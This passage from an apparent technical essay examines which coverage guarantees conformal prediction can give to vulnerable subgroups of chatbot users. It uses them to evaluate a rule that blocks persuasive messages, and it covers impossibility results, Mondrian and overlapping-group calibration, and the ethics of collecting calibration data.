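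This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the bound rules nothing out for small enough groups. Up to 5% of users could still have a miss rate of 100%, and the bound doesn't show which users they are. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users had possible signs of psychosis or mania, so that whole group could fall within the 5%.

Colombo also gives a tighter bound that uses the variance of coverage across people. In tests on four data sets, including photographs and crime statistics, the estimated variance ranged from 0.007 to 0.015. If the variance were known to be 0.01, at least 95% of people would have coverage of 51% or more. But the bound again guarantees no minimum coverage for the worst-served 1%.

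The variance is also hard to estimate. Colombo's method estimates it from how often the intervals were right for each person's nearest neighbors in the data, and the bound requires a known limit on the error in those rates. If the rates could be off by 5 percentage points, the allowance for error would add about 0.1 to the variance, and the bound would no longer guarantee anything even for 95% of people.

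### Protecting every group above a minimum size

Because no method can guarantee coverage for every individual, Barber and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee of at least 1−α coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Nobody has to name the subgroups in advance. If OpenAI's estimate of the share of people with signs of psychosis or mania is right, a developer who chose δ = 0.0007 would protect them without identifying them.

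The simple way to get this guarantee is to use an ordinary marginal method with a permitted miss rate of αδ instead of α, as already done for the 10% and 1% groups. A group whose share π is at least δ then has a miss rate of at most αδ/π, which is no more than α.

The main result of Barber and colleagues is that, although these intervals are wide, no other method does essentially better. Let L(1−a) be the shortest average length that intervals could have with marginal coverage 1−a if the developer knew the population's distribution exactly. If the features have no atoms, then any method that protects every subgroup of share δ has an average length of at least

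the minimum, over all c between 0 and 1, of (1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαδ).

The constant c determines how many users get an empty interval, which is certain to miss. With c = 1, no one does, and the developer gives everyone an interval with marginal coverage 1−αδ, as above. With a smaller c, the developer gives empty intervals to a few randomly chosen users and wider intervals to everyone else to compensate. With c = 0, this becomes the useless method that reports the entire scale 95% of the time. Empty intervals reduce the average length only slightly, because the factor in front is never less than 1−α and L(1−cαδ) is never less than L(1−αδ). So at α = 0.05, no method can have an average length more than 5% below L(1−αδ).

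A guarantee for every subgroup must hold even for subgroups chosen after the responses are known. Suppose the developer has collected all the responses and picks out the 0.07% of people whose responses were the most surprising. If everyone's features are unique, a list of those people's features describes them exactly, so they count as a subgroup. Barber and colleagues prove that the method must cover 95% of even these people, so its intervals must extend far into the tails of the response distribution.

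The table shows the results of the αδ method for the shares from the previous section, with α = 0.05. The last column gives the distance from the prediction to either end of the interval, assuming that prediction errors follow a bell curve. Ordinary 95% intervals need 19 calibration cases and extend 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

| Smallest group to protect | Share δ | Marginal coverage needed | Fewest calibration cases for a finite interval | Standard deviations either side |
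|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 11% | 99.45% | 181 | 2.78 |
| Users with indicators of suicidal planning | 0.15% | 99.9925% | 13,333 | 3.96 |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 99.9965% | 28,571 | 4.14 |
| Messages with such signs | 0.01% | 99.9995% | 199,999 | 4.56 |

For δ = 0.0007, the permitted miss rate is 0.05 × 0.0007 = 0.000035. The interval is finite only if n + 1 is at least 1/0.000035, or about 28,571.4, so n must be at least 28,571.

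An interval that extends 4.14 standard deviations either side of the prediction is a little over twice as wide as the ordinary one. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a tolerance of 20, the rule could approve a message with a predicted shift of zero when it used the ordinary interval. With the wider interval, it could approve only messages predicted to backfire by more than 21 points.

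The bell curve is also an optimistic assumption. If errors follow a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails, the interval grows from 2.1 standard deviations to 7.3. With exactly 28,571 calibration cases, the largest error again sets the width, so one participant who misread the scale could widen the interval enough to stop the system from sending anything.

### Limiting which groups count

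Much of this cost goes on groups that nobody cares about, such as users whose third message has an even number of letters. Barber and colleagues therefore let the developer choose a family of groups and require coverage only for the groups in the family with a share of at least δ. (The simplest such family splits users into a few fixed groups that don't overlap, and the developer calibrates within each.)

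Whether useful intervals are possible depends on how flexible the family of groups is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. A family shatters a set of people if, for every possible selection from the set, some group in the family includes all the selected people and none of the others in the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter.

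The family of groups "everyone under age a", for all values of a, can shatter a single user, since some age limits include that user and others don't. It can't shatter two users aged 14 and 40, because every group that includes the 40-year-old also includes the 14-year-old. Its VC dimension is therefore 1. The family "everyone between ages a and b" can shatter those two users, but not if a third aged 25 is added, because every group that includes the youngest and oldest also includes the 25-year-old. Its VC dimension is therefore 2.

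A more useful family contains every group defined by a risk score, where people belong to the group if a weighted sum of their features exceeds a cutoff. With d numerical features, this family has a VC dimension of d + 1, while the family of all possible groups has an infinite VC dimension.

Barber and colleagues prove a result in each direction:

- **Too flexible.** If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of people with known responses, the restriction doesn't help. The lower bound on average length is the same as for all possible groups. (This result uses a slightly stricter version of the VC dimension, in which the family must shatter almost every set of that size. It also requires the guarantee to hold for all exchangeable data. For independent draws, they could prove it only for dimensions far above n².)
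- **Simple enough.** If the VC dimension is below a constant times δn/log²(n), where n now counts only the calibration set, useful intervals are possible. Their method calculates a cutoff from the members of each group that the user belongs to and applies the largest of these cutoffs. With high probability, the resulting interval is close to the one that the same procedure would give if the developer knew the true distribution of errors in every group.

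Suppose a predictor summarizes each conversation as 4,096 numbers, and the developer wants to protect every group that a risk score on those numbers could define. This collection of groups has a VC dimension of 4,097, so with data from 2,047 or fewer people, the developer can do no better than the αδ method.

The condition for useful intervals is harder to quantify because Barber and colleagues don't specify the constant. If the constant were 1, age limits with δ = 11% would need about 300 calibration cases, while risk scores on just ten features with δ = 0.07% would need about 3.6 million. Only the contrast between these figures means much. Useful intervals are feasible for a few simple, fairly large groups, but not for a rich family that includes very small groups.

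### Profiles that repeat, and conversations that don't

The impossibility theorem does not apply to profiles that many people share exactly. A developer can calibrate on the people with such a profile alone, and a 95% interval requires at least 19 of them. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 profiles. If all were equally common, 19 people for each would total 19,456 participants, a large but not impossible number.

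Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible profiles. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study what happens between the extremes of a few common profiles and profiles that never repeat. They ask how precisely a developer can estimate the average response for a profile, which is a different question from coverage but meets a similar obstacle. For a sample of n people, the critical number of profiles is about n². Far above that number, probably no two people in the sample share a profile, and the developer faces the same difficulty as if the features were continuous. For 1,000 people, n² is a million, and 20 yes-or-no features already produce slightly more profiles than that. In real data, most combinations may be so rare that the effective number of profiles is much smaller.

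The proof also works for a chatbot, with a small correction. The correction is needed because the features include the conversation so far, and every possible conversation is an atom, since text consists of a finite set of characters and each conversation has some tiny probability. Suppose one user in a million has profile x, and the developer has data from 28,571 people. The chance that any of them has profile x is at most 2.9%. By the same argument as before, a method that guarantees conditional coverage must include any given response in the interval for x with probability at least 95% − 2.9%, or about 92%. A long conversation is far rarer than one in a million, so the correction for it is even smaller.

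The developer could leave out the conversation and keep only coarse features, such as age band and country. Different people would then share the same profile, which would make a guarantee for each profile possible. But that guarantee would hold only on average over everyone with the profile, including people in crisis and people who are calm. The signs that distinguish them are mostly in the conversation, where OpenAI looked for them.

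### Assuming that similar people respond similarly

Another way to get exact conditional coverage is to make strong assumptions about how responses depend on features. Tibshirani and colleagues note that the textbook interval for linear regression has it for every x if responses are a linear function of the features plus bell-curve noise with the same spread for everyone. Few people would believe that responses to persuasion meet these conditions.

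Lei and Wasserman make the weaker assumption that the distribution of responses changes gradually as the features change. Formally, the densities of the response for two profiles may differ by at most a constant times the distance between the profiles (a Lipschitz condition). Their method divides the space of profiles into small cubes and calibrates within each one. Coverage within each cube needs no smoothness assumption. As the sample grows, the cubes shrink, and under smoothness and some further technical conditions, the coverage for each profile approaches 1−α.

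How fast this happens depends on the number of features, d. In a typical case, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n/n)^(1/(d+3)). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with one feature and 8,192 times as much with ten. Lei and Wasserman prove that no method can improve on this rate under their assumptions, and they describe their intervals as unsuitable for problems with many features.

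Recent papers refine these results but still need assumptions. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) gives finite-sample coverage bounds that hold simultaneously for every profile within a set distance of a chosen one, under continuity conditions. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a bound for a single profile that requires regular behavior only near that profile, though the bound's constants may differ between profiles. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) relies on estimating the whole distribution of prediction errors for each profile, which becomes harder with more features and less smoothness.

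*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) avoids smoothness assumptions by offering a weaker guarantee. One version of the method limits the root-mean-square miss rate across neighborhoods of similar people, which penalizes very high miss rates more than an ordinary average does. If the root-mean-square rate is at most 5%, then at most 0.25% of neighborhoods, weighted by how common they are, can have a miss rate of 100%, compared with 5% under the same limit on an ordinary average. A group that makes up 0.07% of the population could still fall entirely within that 0.25%.

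The smoothness assumption means that people in crisis whose recorded features differ slightly respond to messages in almost the same way. This could be wrong if responses change sharply at some threshold. A user might be barely affected by a frightening message on Monday and overwhelmed by a similar one on Tuesday after two nights without sleep, even though the recorded features of the two conversations are nearly identical. Then the Lipschitz condition either fails or holds only with a very large L, which requires cubes so small that each contains almost no calibration cases.

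When the cubes are too large, the problem with marginal coverage recurs within them, because a cutoff that works for a cube's many calm users can still fail for the few in crisis.

Another of Lei and Wasserman's conditions is doubtful for vulnerable people. The density of profiles must be above some positive minimum everywhere, so no kind of person in the population can be arbitrarily rare. The lower that minimum, the more data the method needs before the rarest cubes contain enough people.

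The developer can't check from the data alone whether responses are smooth enough, because an abrupt exception can be too rare to appear in the sample. The impossibility proof works by adding such an exception. Lee and Barber describe a similar result for estimates of average responses, where confidence intervals can narrow at the ideal rate if the developer knows the degree of smoothness beforehand, but not otherwise. A safety case that relied on smoothness would need some other reason to assume it, such as clinical evidence about how quickly people's reactions change at the onset of a crisis. The studies of chatbot harm described earlier recorded how long symptoms lasted, but not how abruptly people's responses to messages changed.

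Even if smoothness held, it wouldn't be enough, because conditional coverage depends only on the recorded features. If these don't record when the user with 200 conversations is in crisis, an interval that fails in all 10 crisis conversations can still have exactly 95% coverage for that user's profile.

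## What does calibrating separately for each group guarantee?

A developer can guarantee 95% coverage for each of a few groups chosen in advance, though no method can guarantee it for each individual. The simplest way is Mondrian conformal prediction, in which the developer divides users into groups that don't overlap and runs split conformal prediction separately in each one.

### One cutoff per group

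The predictor stays the same for everyone, and only the calibration changes:

1. Write down a rule that assigns every person to exactly one cell, such as ordinary adults, minors or distressed users. (A distressed fifteen-year-old fits two of these, so the rule has to choose one or create a fourth cell.)
2. Within each cell, find the cutoff with the split conformal formula, counting only that cell's n people.
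3. For a new person, report the prediction plus or minus the cutoff of their cell.

In the worst case for the invented service with 1,000 calibration people, the 40 minors and distressed users have the 40 largest errors. Suppose the adults' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the largest error among the minors is 60 points. A single cutoff for everyone would be about 26 points. The table gives the separate cutoffs at α = 0.05 and the predicted shifts that the approval rule would accept with a tolerance of 20 points.

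| Group | Calibration people | Position of the cutoff | Cutoff | Approved predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 960 | 913th | 19.6 | Below 0.4 |
| Minors | 30 | 30th | 60 | Below −40 |
| Distressed users | 10 | 11th, which doesn't exist | Infinite | None |

With the single cutoff, the rule would approve messages with predicted shifts below −6 for all three groups. With separate cutoffs, the rule is more lenient for adults and much stricter for minors, and it blocks every message to distressed users.

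The proof adds one step to the ranking argument for split conformal prediction. By exchangeability, every order of the 1,000 calibration people and the new person is equally likely. Suppose the new person turns out to be a minor. Reordering the minors among themselves doesn't change which places hold minors, so, given those places, every order of the 31 minors is still equally likely. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) state this step as a lemma in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*. The new minor's error is therefore equally likely to hold any of the 31 ranks, and it is no larger than the largest calibration error among minors with probability 30/31, or 96.8%.

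For the approval rule, calibrating separately for each group removes the division by the group share π. At most 5% of the messages proposed for minors end in a harmful approval, however few minors there are. The developer can also choose a different α for each cell, such as 1% for minors. The guarantee also holds when the mix of users changes. If the share of minors doubles during the school holidays, coverage within each cell stays the same, as long as each cell still contains the same kinds of people.

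### What an average within a group can hide

The guarantee for minors is still an average over minors. If coverage is 100% for nine-tenths of them and 50% for the rest, the group's coverage is 95%.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, measured such gaps in a system that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. After they calibrated it separately for men and women with a coverage target of 90%, coverage within one occupation still differed by 16.1 percentage points between men and women. Adjusting the error scores for particular combinations of gender and occupation, then recalibrating by gender, reduced the largest gap to 9.0 points and kept the guarantee for each gender. Such adjustments are limited because, as long as a group's overall coverage stays fixed, raising coverage for some of its members lowers it for others.

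A 5% limit on harmful approvals can also be too weak. If only 2% of the messages proposed for minors would move them past the tolerance, the rule could approve them all and stay within the limit. Vovk offers a stronger guarantee by letting the cells depend on the true response as well as on the person's features. The developer creates a separate cell for minors whose true shift is at or above the tolerance. To build a new minor's prediction set, the developer compares each possible shift with the cutoff for the cell that shift would put the minor in. At least 95% of minors whom a message would move past the tolerance get a set that contains their true shift. The rule blocks a message if any part of the set reaches the tolerance, so it blocks at least 95% of the harmful messages. The calibration data must include at least 19 minors whom a message moved that far, though, for the cutoff to be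 finite.

### The smallest usable cell

Each cell now needs at least 19 people of its own for a finite 95% interval, 99 for a finite 99% interval, and 999 for a finite 99.9% interval.

Aldirawi and Guo show that no other formula would avoid the infinite interval. Suppose a cell has 18 people, the predictor was exactly right about all of them, and a rule reports the prediction for the next person plus or minus some finite distance t. Now imagine 19 people in random order, with the predictor exactly right about 18 of them and wrong by more than t about the other. With probability 1/19, that exception is the new person. The developer then sees 18 perfect predictions, and the interval misses. Since 1/19 is about 5.3%, the rule's miss rate is above the promised 5%.

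The theorem applies to deterministic rules that use only the cell's own calibration data and must be valid for every exchangeable distribution. Below the floor, such a rule must report the widest interval available when the calibration data are perfect. A stronger version covers rules that ignore the order of the calibration people and can choose any width in a continuous range with finite endpoints, such as 0 to 100 points. These rules must report the widest interval whatever the calibration data.

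Aldirawi and Guo say that this is a worst-case result, which doesn't show that a particular population needs such wide intervals. It also doesn't apply to rules that borrow data from other cells, as the αδ method does.

Above the floor, coverage changes in steps. With 19 to 38 people, the 95% cutoff is the largest error in the cell, so at 38 people coverage is 38/39, or 97.4%, and the interval is wider than it needs to be. With a 39th person, the developer can use the second-largest error, which lowers coverage to exactly 95%. A developer who has recruited 38 people from a rare group should therefore try hard to find one more.

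### Recruiting from a rare group

If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample would need about 27,000 users to include 19 of them on average, and about 38,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least 19. The αδ method requires a similar number (28,571) to protect every group of that size without naming any. But when the group is named, its interval depends only on its own members' errors, and everyone else keeps a separate, probably narrower, interval.

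The developer doesn't have to sample at random and can choose how many people to recruit from each group, because the proof takes group memberships as given and uses only the random order of people within a cell. For their method, Gao and colleagues explicitly require that people in the calibration set and new users be exchangeable given their group. A developer could therefore recruit 19 people with psychosis or mania through clinics and leave out the other 27,000 people.

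This avoids the problem of finding people, but it assumes that the 19 respond to messages in the same way, statistically, as the group's members who will use the service. Clinic patients who agree to join a study may be in treatment and have someone looking after them, while the users who most need protection may be alone in a first episode that nobody has noticed. Recruiting by existing diagnosis would miss these users, as it would have missed many of the people in the harm reports described earlier.

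The group must also be defined the same way in calibration and in use. If a psychiatrist identifies the recruits but an automated detector identifies the users, the two sets of people may differ. The mix of conditions within the group must match too. If the AI's errors differ between people with mania and people with psychosis, recruiting too many people with either condition gives the wrong cutoff for the combined group.

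### Coverage with the calibration set in use

Even with perfect recruitment, the developer could be unlucky in which 19 people take part, because the 95% is an average over calibration sets. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that hospitals calibrate a model once and then use it on many patients, so they never experience that average. They calibrated a classifier of tissue images with a 90% target on many different sets of 10 images. Coverage on new images was below 85% for 19% of the sets. With 200 images per set, coverage never fell below 85%.

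For 19 users at α = 0.05, the cutoff is the largest of the 19 errors. Coverage falls below 90% exactly when all 19 come from the smallest 90% of errors in the group, which has probability 0.9^19, the 13.5% mentioned earlier.

If the people are independent draws and ties are impossible, the true coverage of a cutoff at position k follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* and warn that calibrating by group makes the problem worse, because it splits even a large data set into small parts. The average coverage is 95% in every row of this table.

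| People in the cell | Distribution of true coverage | Standard deviation | Coverage in the unluckiest 5% of cases | Chance of coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(19, 1) | 4.8 points | Below 85.4% | 13.5% |
| 99 | Beta(95, 5) | 2.2 points | Below 91.0% | 2.5% |
| 999 | Beta(950, 50) | 0.7 points | Below 93.8% | Less than one in a million |

With more groups, at least one is more likely to have low coverage by chance. If there are ten separate groups of 19 people, there is a 77% chance that coverage is below 90% in at least one of them, and the calibration data don't show which.

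A safety case would do better to limit the risk of an unlucky calibration set directly, and Vovk's results show how many people that requires. To be 95% confident that true coverage is at least 95%, the developer can use the largest error among 59 people as the threshold, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. The same confidence in 99% coverage requires 299 people. If a group makes up 0.07% of users, finding 59 members by random sampling would take about 84,000 users.

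Using the same people for both training and calibration saves scarce participants, and some methods that do this still guarantee coverage on average. However, Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, prove that two of the best-known methods, full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, can't guarantee anything similar for the data set in use without further assumptions. In the worst case, coverage is close to 100% for most data sets and close to zero for a fraction α of them.

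### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

No comparable audit of predicted beliefs exists, but one in medicine has a similar structure. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease progresses in two groups of research volunteers, one of 400 people and one of 658. Two models used data from each person's first visit to forecast brain and cognitive measurements 12, 24 and 48 months later. A forecast counted as covered only if every measurement at the follow-up visit fell within its band.

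The researchers examined nine attributes, including age, sex, race, genetic risk and severity of disease. For eight of them, they named the highest-risk subgroup before looking at the coverage. Sex had no obvious riskier group, so they chose men by convention. They divided the volunteers into ten parts and rotated the parts. In the smaller group, each round had about 290 people for training, 73 for calibration and 37 for testing. The table shows results from that group for one of the models, with a coverage target of 95%.

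| Subgroup | Test visits | One cutoff for everyone | Separate cutoffs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Low score on a cognitive test | 45 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| High dementia rating | 40 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 94.5% | 76.4% | 94.5% |
| Non-white | 81 | 100% | 82.7% | 97.5% |
| Men | 277 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

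Separate calibration made coverage worse in every row. Across both data sets, both models and targets of 90% and 95%, it left 71% of the high-risk subgroups more than a point below target, compared with 44% for a single cutoff. (The abstract says that population-level bands failed in 57 of 68 cases, or 84%, which doesn't match the 44%. The larger figure may count failures by either method.)

Zhong and colleagues changed the Mondrian method, so this result doesn't contradict its guarantee. An infinite band is useless to a clinician, so when a cell was too small for a finite one, they set the band's width to the cell's largest error. Coverage in a cell with n people is then n/(n+1), which is 50% for one person and 67% for two. The observed coverage followed this formula closely. Zhong and colleagues call this kind of failure "rarity", and more data fixes it.

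Their other mechanism, tail-heaviness, affects the single cutoff. Some subgroups have more very large errors than the population does, so the common band is too narrow for them, however much data is used to set it. Among the larger cells, the correlation between a subgroup's coverage and the size of its own cutoff relative to the common one was −0.83. Coverage fell 6.1 points short of target on average for subgroups defined by genetic risk or disease severity, while those defined by sex, age, education or race had no average shortfall. The latter average still includes shortfalls of about 5 points for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points for people with little education.

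The remedy gives each subgroup its own cutoff, which deals with the heavy tails, but never one smaller than the common cutoff. To make the cells larger, the researchers pool errors from the other rounds, always scoring each person with a model that didn't train on them. This increases a typical cell from about 17 visits to 78. The remedy reached the target for 91% of the high-risk subgroups. Its bands were about 1.2 times as wide as a pooled common band in the median case, and about twice as wide for people with high dementia ratings.

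These subgroups are small enough that a single visit changes coverage by about 2 points, so the differences between 93% and 95% mean little, but the drop to 57.8% is far too large to explain that way. The pooling also lowers the proven overall guarantee at a 95% target to about 90%, minus a further correction. The remedy still fell short for some people with two risk factors. Coverage was 91% for carriers of the risk gene who also had high dementia ratings, a group with only about 12 visits for calibration.

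An infinite interval is still useful in an approval rule because it blocks the message. A developer who copied the clinical shortcut and used the largest error from three distressed users would have a rule that approves messages but has only 75% coverage. The lower limit on cutoffs is worth copying because it can only make the rule stricter, but it should be added to the 19-person minimum, not replace it.

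### Equal coverage and unequal benefit

Separate calibration gives the widest intervals to the groups whose responses are hardest to predict. If people use these intervals to make decisions, equal coverage can leave some groups worse off.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 paid participants, who identified a person's occupation from a photo or biography, or their emotion from a voice recording. Some participants had no help, and others saw a model's set of likely answers, produced with 90% coverage. The researchers compared how much the sets helped participants judge different groups of people in the photos, biographies and recordings.

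For photos, separate calibration by age group reduced the largest difference in coverage from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points. But it increased the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 answers, and long lists of possible answers don't help much. Under marginal calibration, the odds of a correct answer improved 1.26 times as much for the most-helped age group as for the least-helped one, and separate calibration raised that ratio to 1.51. The corresponding ratio between men and women rose from 1.12 to 1.33 for biographies and from 1.01 to 1.28 for recordings. For photos of older people, separately calibrated sets seemed to make participants less accurate than they were with no help, but that result was not statistically significant.

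Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, extended the comparison to more methods and a fourth task, with language models making the decisions instead of people. Separate calibration by group was never the fairest method. Marginal and separate calibration ranked in the same order with language models as with human participants, but the effect sizes often differed greatly, so this is weaker evidence than the human trial. Both papers recommend making prediction sets similar in size across groups instead of equalizing coverage.

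That recommendation makes sense for decision aids, and would apply if a human moderator read the belief-shift intervals and decided what to send. It would be dangerous for an automatic approval rule. In the earlier bell-curve example, intervals of equal width made harmful approvals about seven times as common in the group with the wider spread as among ordinary adults.

Separate calibration also leads the approval rule to block more messages, including some that would have been good for the user. For example, a rule that blocks every large shift in belief in the direction the system argues for would block a message that talks someone out of a delusion. How much this matters depends on what the system does next, such as giving neutral information or no longer responding.

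### The people behind the calibration data

Collecting calibration data from minors and distressed users could cause the harm that the intervals are supposed to prevent. If one in ten proposed messages would move a distressed person past the tolerance, calibrating on 59 distressed people would move about six of them past it. The stronger guarantee, that the rule blocks 95% of harmful messages, requires data from at least 19 people who were moved that far, which would take about 190 participants.

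The precautions that Cresswell and colleagues describe (a consent form, fair pay, suitable content and trying the experiments on themselves first) are reasonable for their study but don't go far enough for vulnerable people. A person in a manic episode may be unable to give meaningful consent, and a child's consent isn't sufficient on its own. Calm adult researchers also can't find out how a message would affect a frightened fourteen-year-old by testing it on themselves.

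Most ways of making the research gentler weaken the guarantee. If participants see only mild messages, the intervals are valid only for mild messages. If the researchers argue only for true or helpful beliefs, they have to assume that people respond to harmful arguments in the same way. If they stop a session when someone becomes upset, the data will lack the largest shifts and the cutoff will be too small. Using logs of messages that users already received avoids new exposure, but the logs record what people said afterwards, not what they would have believed without the messages. Those users also never agreed to take part in an experiment.

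Reusing data can limit the number of people exposed. When the developer trains a new predictor, it can compute the predictor's errors on the old participants' recorded responses, as long as it keeps those people out of the training data. But if a new chatbot argues differently or more persuasively, the old messages are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, and the developer needs new participants.

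A developer can also choose not to collect the data, leaving the cell below 19 people. The ordinary Mondrian method then gives an infinite interval, and the rule blocks every message to that group. The group loses any benefit the messages might have had, but nobody has to be manipulated to calibrate the system. The worst choice would be to skip the research for ethical reasons and then apply the adults' cutoff to the group anyway, because its members would receive the same persuasive messages without consent, supervision or any record of the harm.

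## Can many overlapping groups be protected at once?

Mondrian calibration puts every user in exactly one cell, but people belong to several groups at once. A 15-year-old in acute distress who takes figures of speech literally is a minor, a distressed user and an atypical reasoner, and a developer may want 95% coverage for each of these groups.

### A cell for every combination

The developer could create a separate cell for each combination of groups. Three groups make eight combinations, from people in none of the groups to people in all three. Each extra group can double the number of cells, so m overlapping groups make up to 2^m, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*.

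Suppose there are ten groups, each containing 5% of users, and that belonging to one group is unrelated to belonging to another. With 10,000 calibration people, the cells fill up like this:

| Groups a person belongs to | Number of cells | Share of users | Expected calibration people per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 59.9% | 5,987 |
| One | 10 | 31.5% | 315 |
| Two | 45 | 7.5% | 17 |
| Three | 120 | 1.0% | 0.9 |
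| Four or more | 848 | 0.1% | Under 0.05 |

Only 11 of the 1,024 cells have an expected count of at least 19 people, the minimum for a finite 95% interval. In most of the others the interval would be infinite, so the approval rule would block most messages to people with two or more vulnerabilities. Real memberships are correlated, so some combinations would be more common than these expected counts suggest and others even rarer.

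Aldirawi and Guo ran a small simulation of the problem. Each case had three yes-or-no labels, so there were eight possible answers, and the target miss rate was 10%. With 100 calibration cases, using a single cutoff for everyone gave a miss rate of 12.1% in a rare group. Calibrating separately in each of the eight cells reduced that to 0.5%, but only because the prediction sets then contained an average of 6.30 of the eight possible answers.

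### Taking the widest interval

For families of groups, Barber and colleagues avoid the small cells by letting the groups overlap during calibration. They calculate each group's cutoff from all its members, including those who also belong to other groups, and give a new person the largest cutoff among that person's groups.

If the cutoffs are 35 points for minors, 50 for distressed users and 30 for atypical reasoners, the 15-year-old gets 50.

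The cutoff for minors is large enough for 95% of minors, and no minor gets a smaller one, so coverage among minors is at least 95%. The same is true for the other groups. Each group needs 19 calibration people in total, instead of 19 in every combination of groups. If the prediction is a set of possible answers instead of an interval, the developer takes the union of the groups' sets.

In the simulation by Aldirawi and Guo, the union missed 6.2% of the time in the rare group, and its sets averaged 4.59 answers. These sets were much smaller than the eight-cell method's, but the union still covered more than the 10% target required. Minors who are also distressed get the distressed users' cutoff, which raises coverage among minors above 95% and blocks some messages unnecessarily.

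Aldirawi and Guo also tried adjusting the scores for group membership and then giving everyone one common cutoff, set by the most demanding group. This produced smaller sets than the union in some simulations, but it did worse on 2,428 eye photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy on a five-grade scale. When they used three-quarters of the calibration data to fit the adjustment, too few severe cases remained in 98% of the repetitions, which made the common cutoff infinite. The average set contained 4.99 of the five grades, compared with 3.77 for the union. If an approval rule used a common cutoff, having too little data for one group would block messages to every user.

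Prediction intervals can reach their target coverage in every overlapping group and still fall short across the whole population. Suppose two groups have 100 members each and share 90 of them. If the intervals miss five people who are only in the first group and five who are only in the second, each group has 95% coverage. But the two groups contain only 110 people in total, so with ten misses, overall coverage is 90.9%. Adding "everyone" to the list of groups fixes this.

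### Fitting a cutoff that depends on the groups

The widest-interval method calibrates each group separately. The alternative is to fit all the groups together. Each person's cutoff is then a base amount plus an amount for each group they belong to. For example, the base might be 18 points, with 12 added for minors, 30 for distressed users and 5 for atypical reasoners, so the 15-year-old's cutoff is 65. With ten groups, the developer estimates 11 numbers instead of a separate cutoff for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of groups.

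Quantile regression finds these numbers by minimizing the pinball loss. At the 95% level, every point by which a person's error exceeds their cutoff adds 0.95 to the loss, and every point by which the cutoff exceeds the error adds 0.05. Raising the minors' part of the cutoff by one point lowers the loss by 0.95 for each minor whose error is above the cutoff and raises it by 0.05 for each minor whose error is below it. The total stops falling when about 5% of minors are above, since 5% × 0.95 equals 95% × 0.05. The same balance has to hold for every other group, because the fit can raise or lower each group's part for its members alone.

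Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) put this into a more general framework in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. They start from an identity. Conditional coverage of exactly 1−α is equivalent to

E[f(X) × (1{Y is in C(X)} − (1−α))] = 0 for every weighting function f.

The term 1{Y is in C(X)} equals 1 if the interval contains Y and 0 if it doesn't. The bracket is therefore the difference between a person's result and the target, and f determines how much that person counts. The equation is marginal coverage if f is 1 for everybody, and coverage among minors if f is 1 for minors and 0 for everyone else. A developer can't guarantee the equation for every possible f, but can require it for a smaller, chosen class of functions. For overlapping groups, that class contains every weighted sum of group memberships.

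The same equation applies when the mix of users changes. Setting f to 3 for minors and 1 for everyone else describes a service where minors have become three times as common relative to other users. Coverage still holds on that service as long as people with the same features respond as they did before.

A regression fitted only to the calibration people would follow their errors too closely and do worse on new people. Gibbs and colleagues correct for this by including the new person in the fit:

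1. Pick a possible response y for the new person, such as a shift of 30 points.
2. Add the person to the calibration set as if y were their true response, and fit the regression.
3. Keep y in the interval if its error is no larger than the cutoff that the regression gives this person.
4. Do this for every possible y. (In practice, a shortcut finds the end of the interval without trying them all.)

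When y is the true response, the new person is one of n+1 exchangeable people in the regression, so the 5% balance also applies to them. Coverage in each group is then at least 1−α and at most 1−α + |G|/((n+1)π), where |G| is the number of groups and π is the group's share. (n+1)π is roughly the number of calibration people in the group. If there are ten groups and a group has 1,000 calibration people, its coverage exceeds the target by at most about one percentage point. A randomized version has exactly 1−α coverage in every group.

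The minimum of 19 people per group still applies. If a group has only 18 calibration members, raising its part of the cutoff by one point reduces the loss on the new member by 0.95 and increases it on the others by at most 18 × 0.05 = 0.90. The fitted cutoff therefore rises until it includes y, however extreme y is, so the interval is infinite.

Including the new person makes a difference. Without this correction, ordinary quantile regression could fall far short of its target in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, even with fairly large samples. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) found a milder shortfall in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, which applies the method to sets of answers sampled from a language model. In their simulation, which had ten levels of prompt difficulty and 10,000 calibration prompts, a single cutoff failed too often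 on the hard prompts. A cutoff fitted to difficulty without the correction did better, but the corrected method came closest to the target at every level.

### Kandinsky conformal prediction

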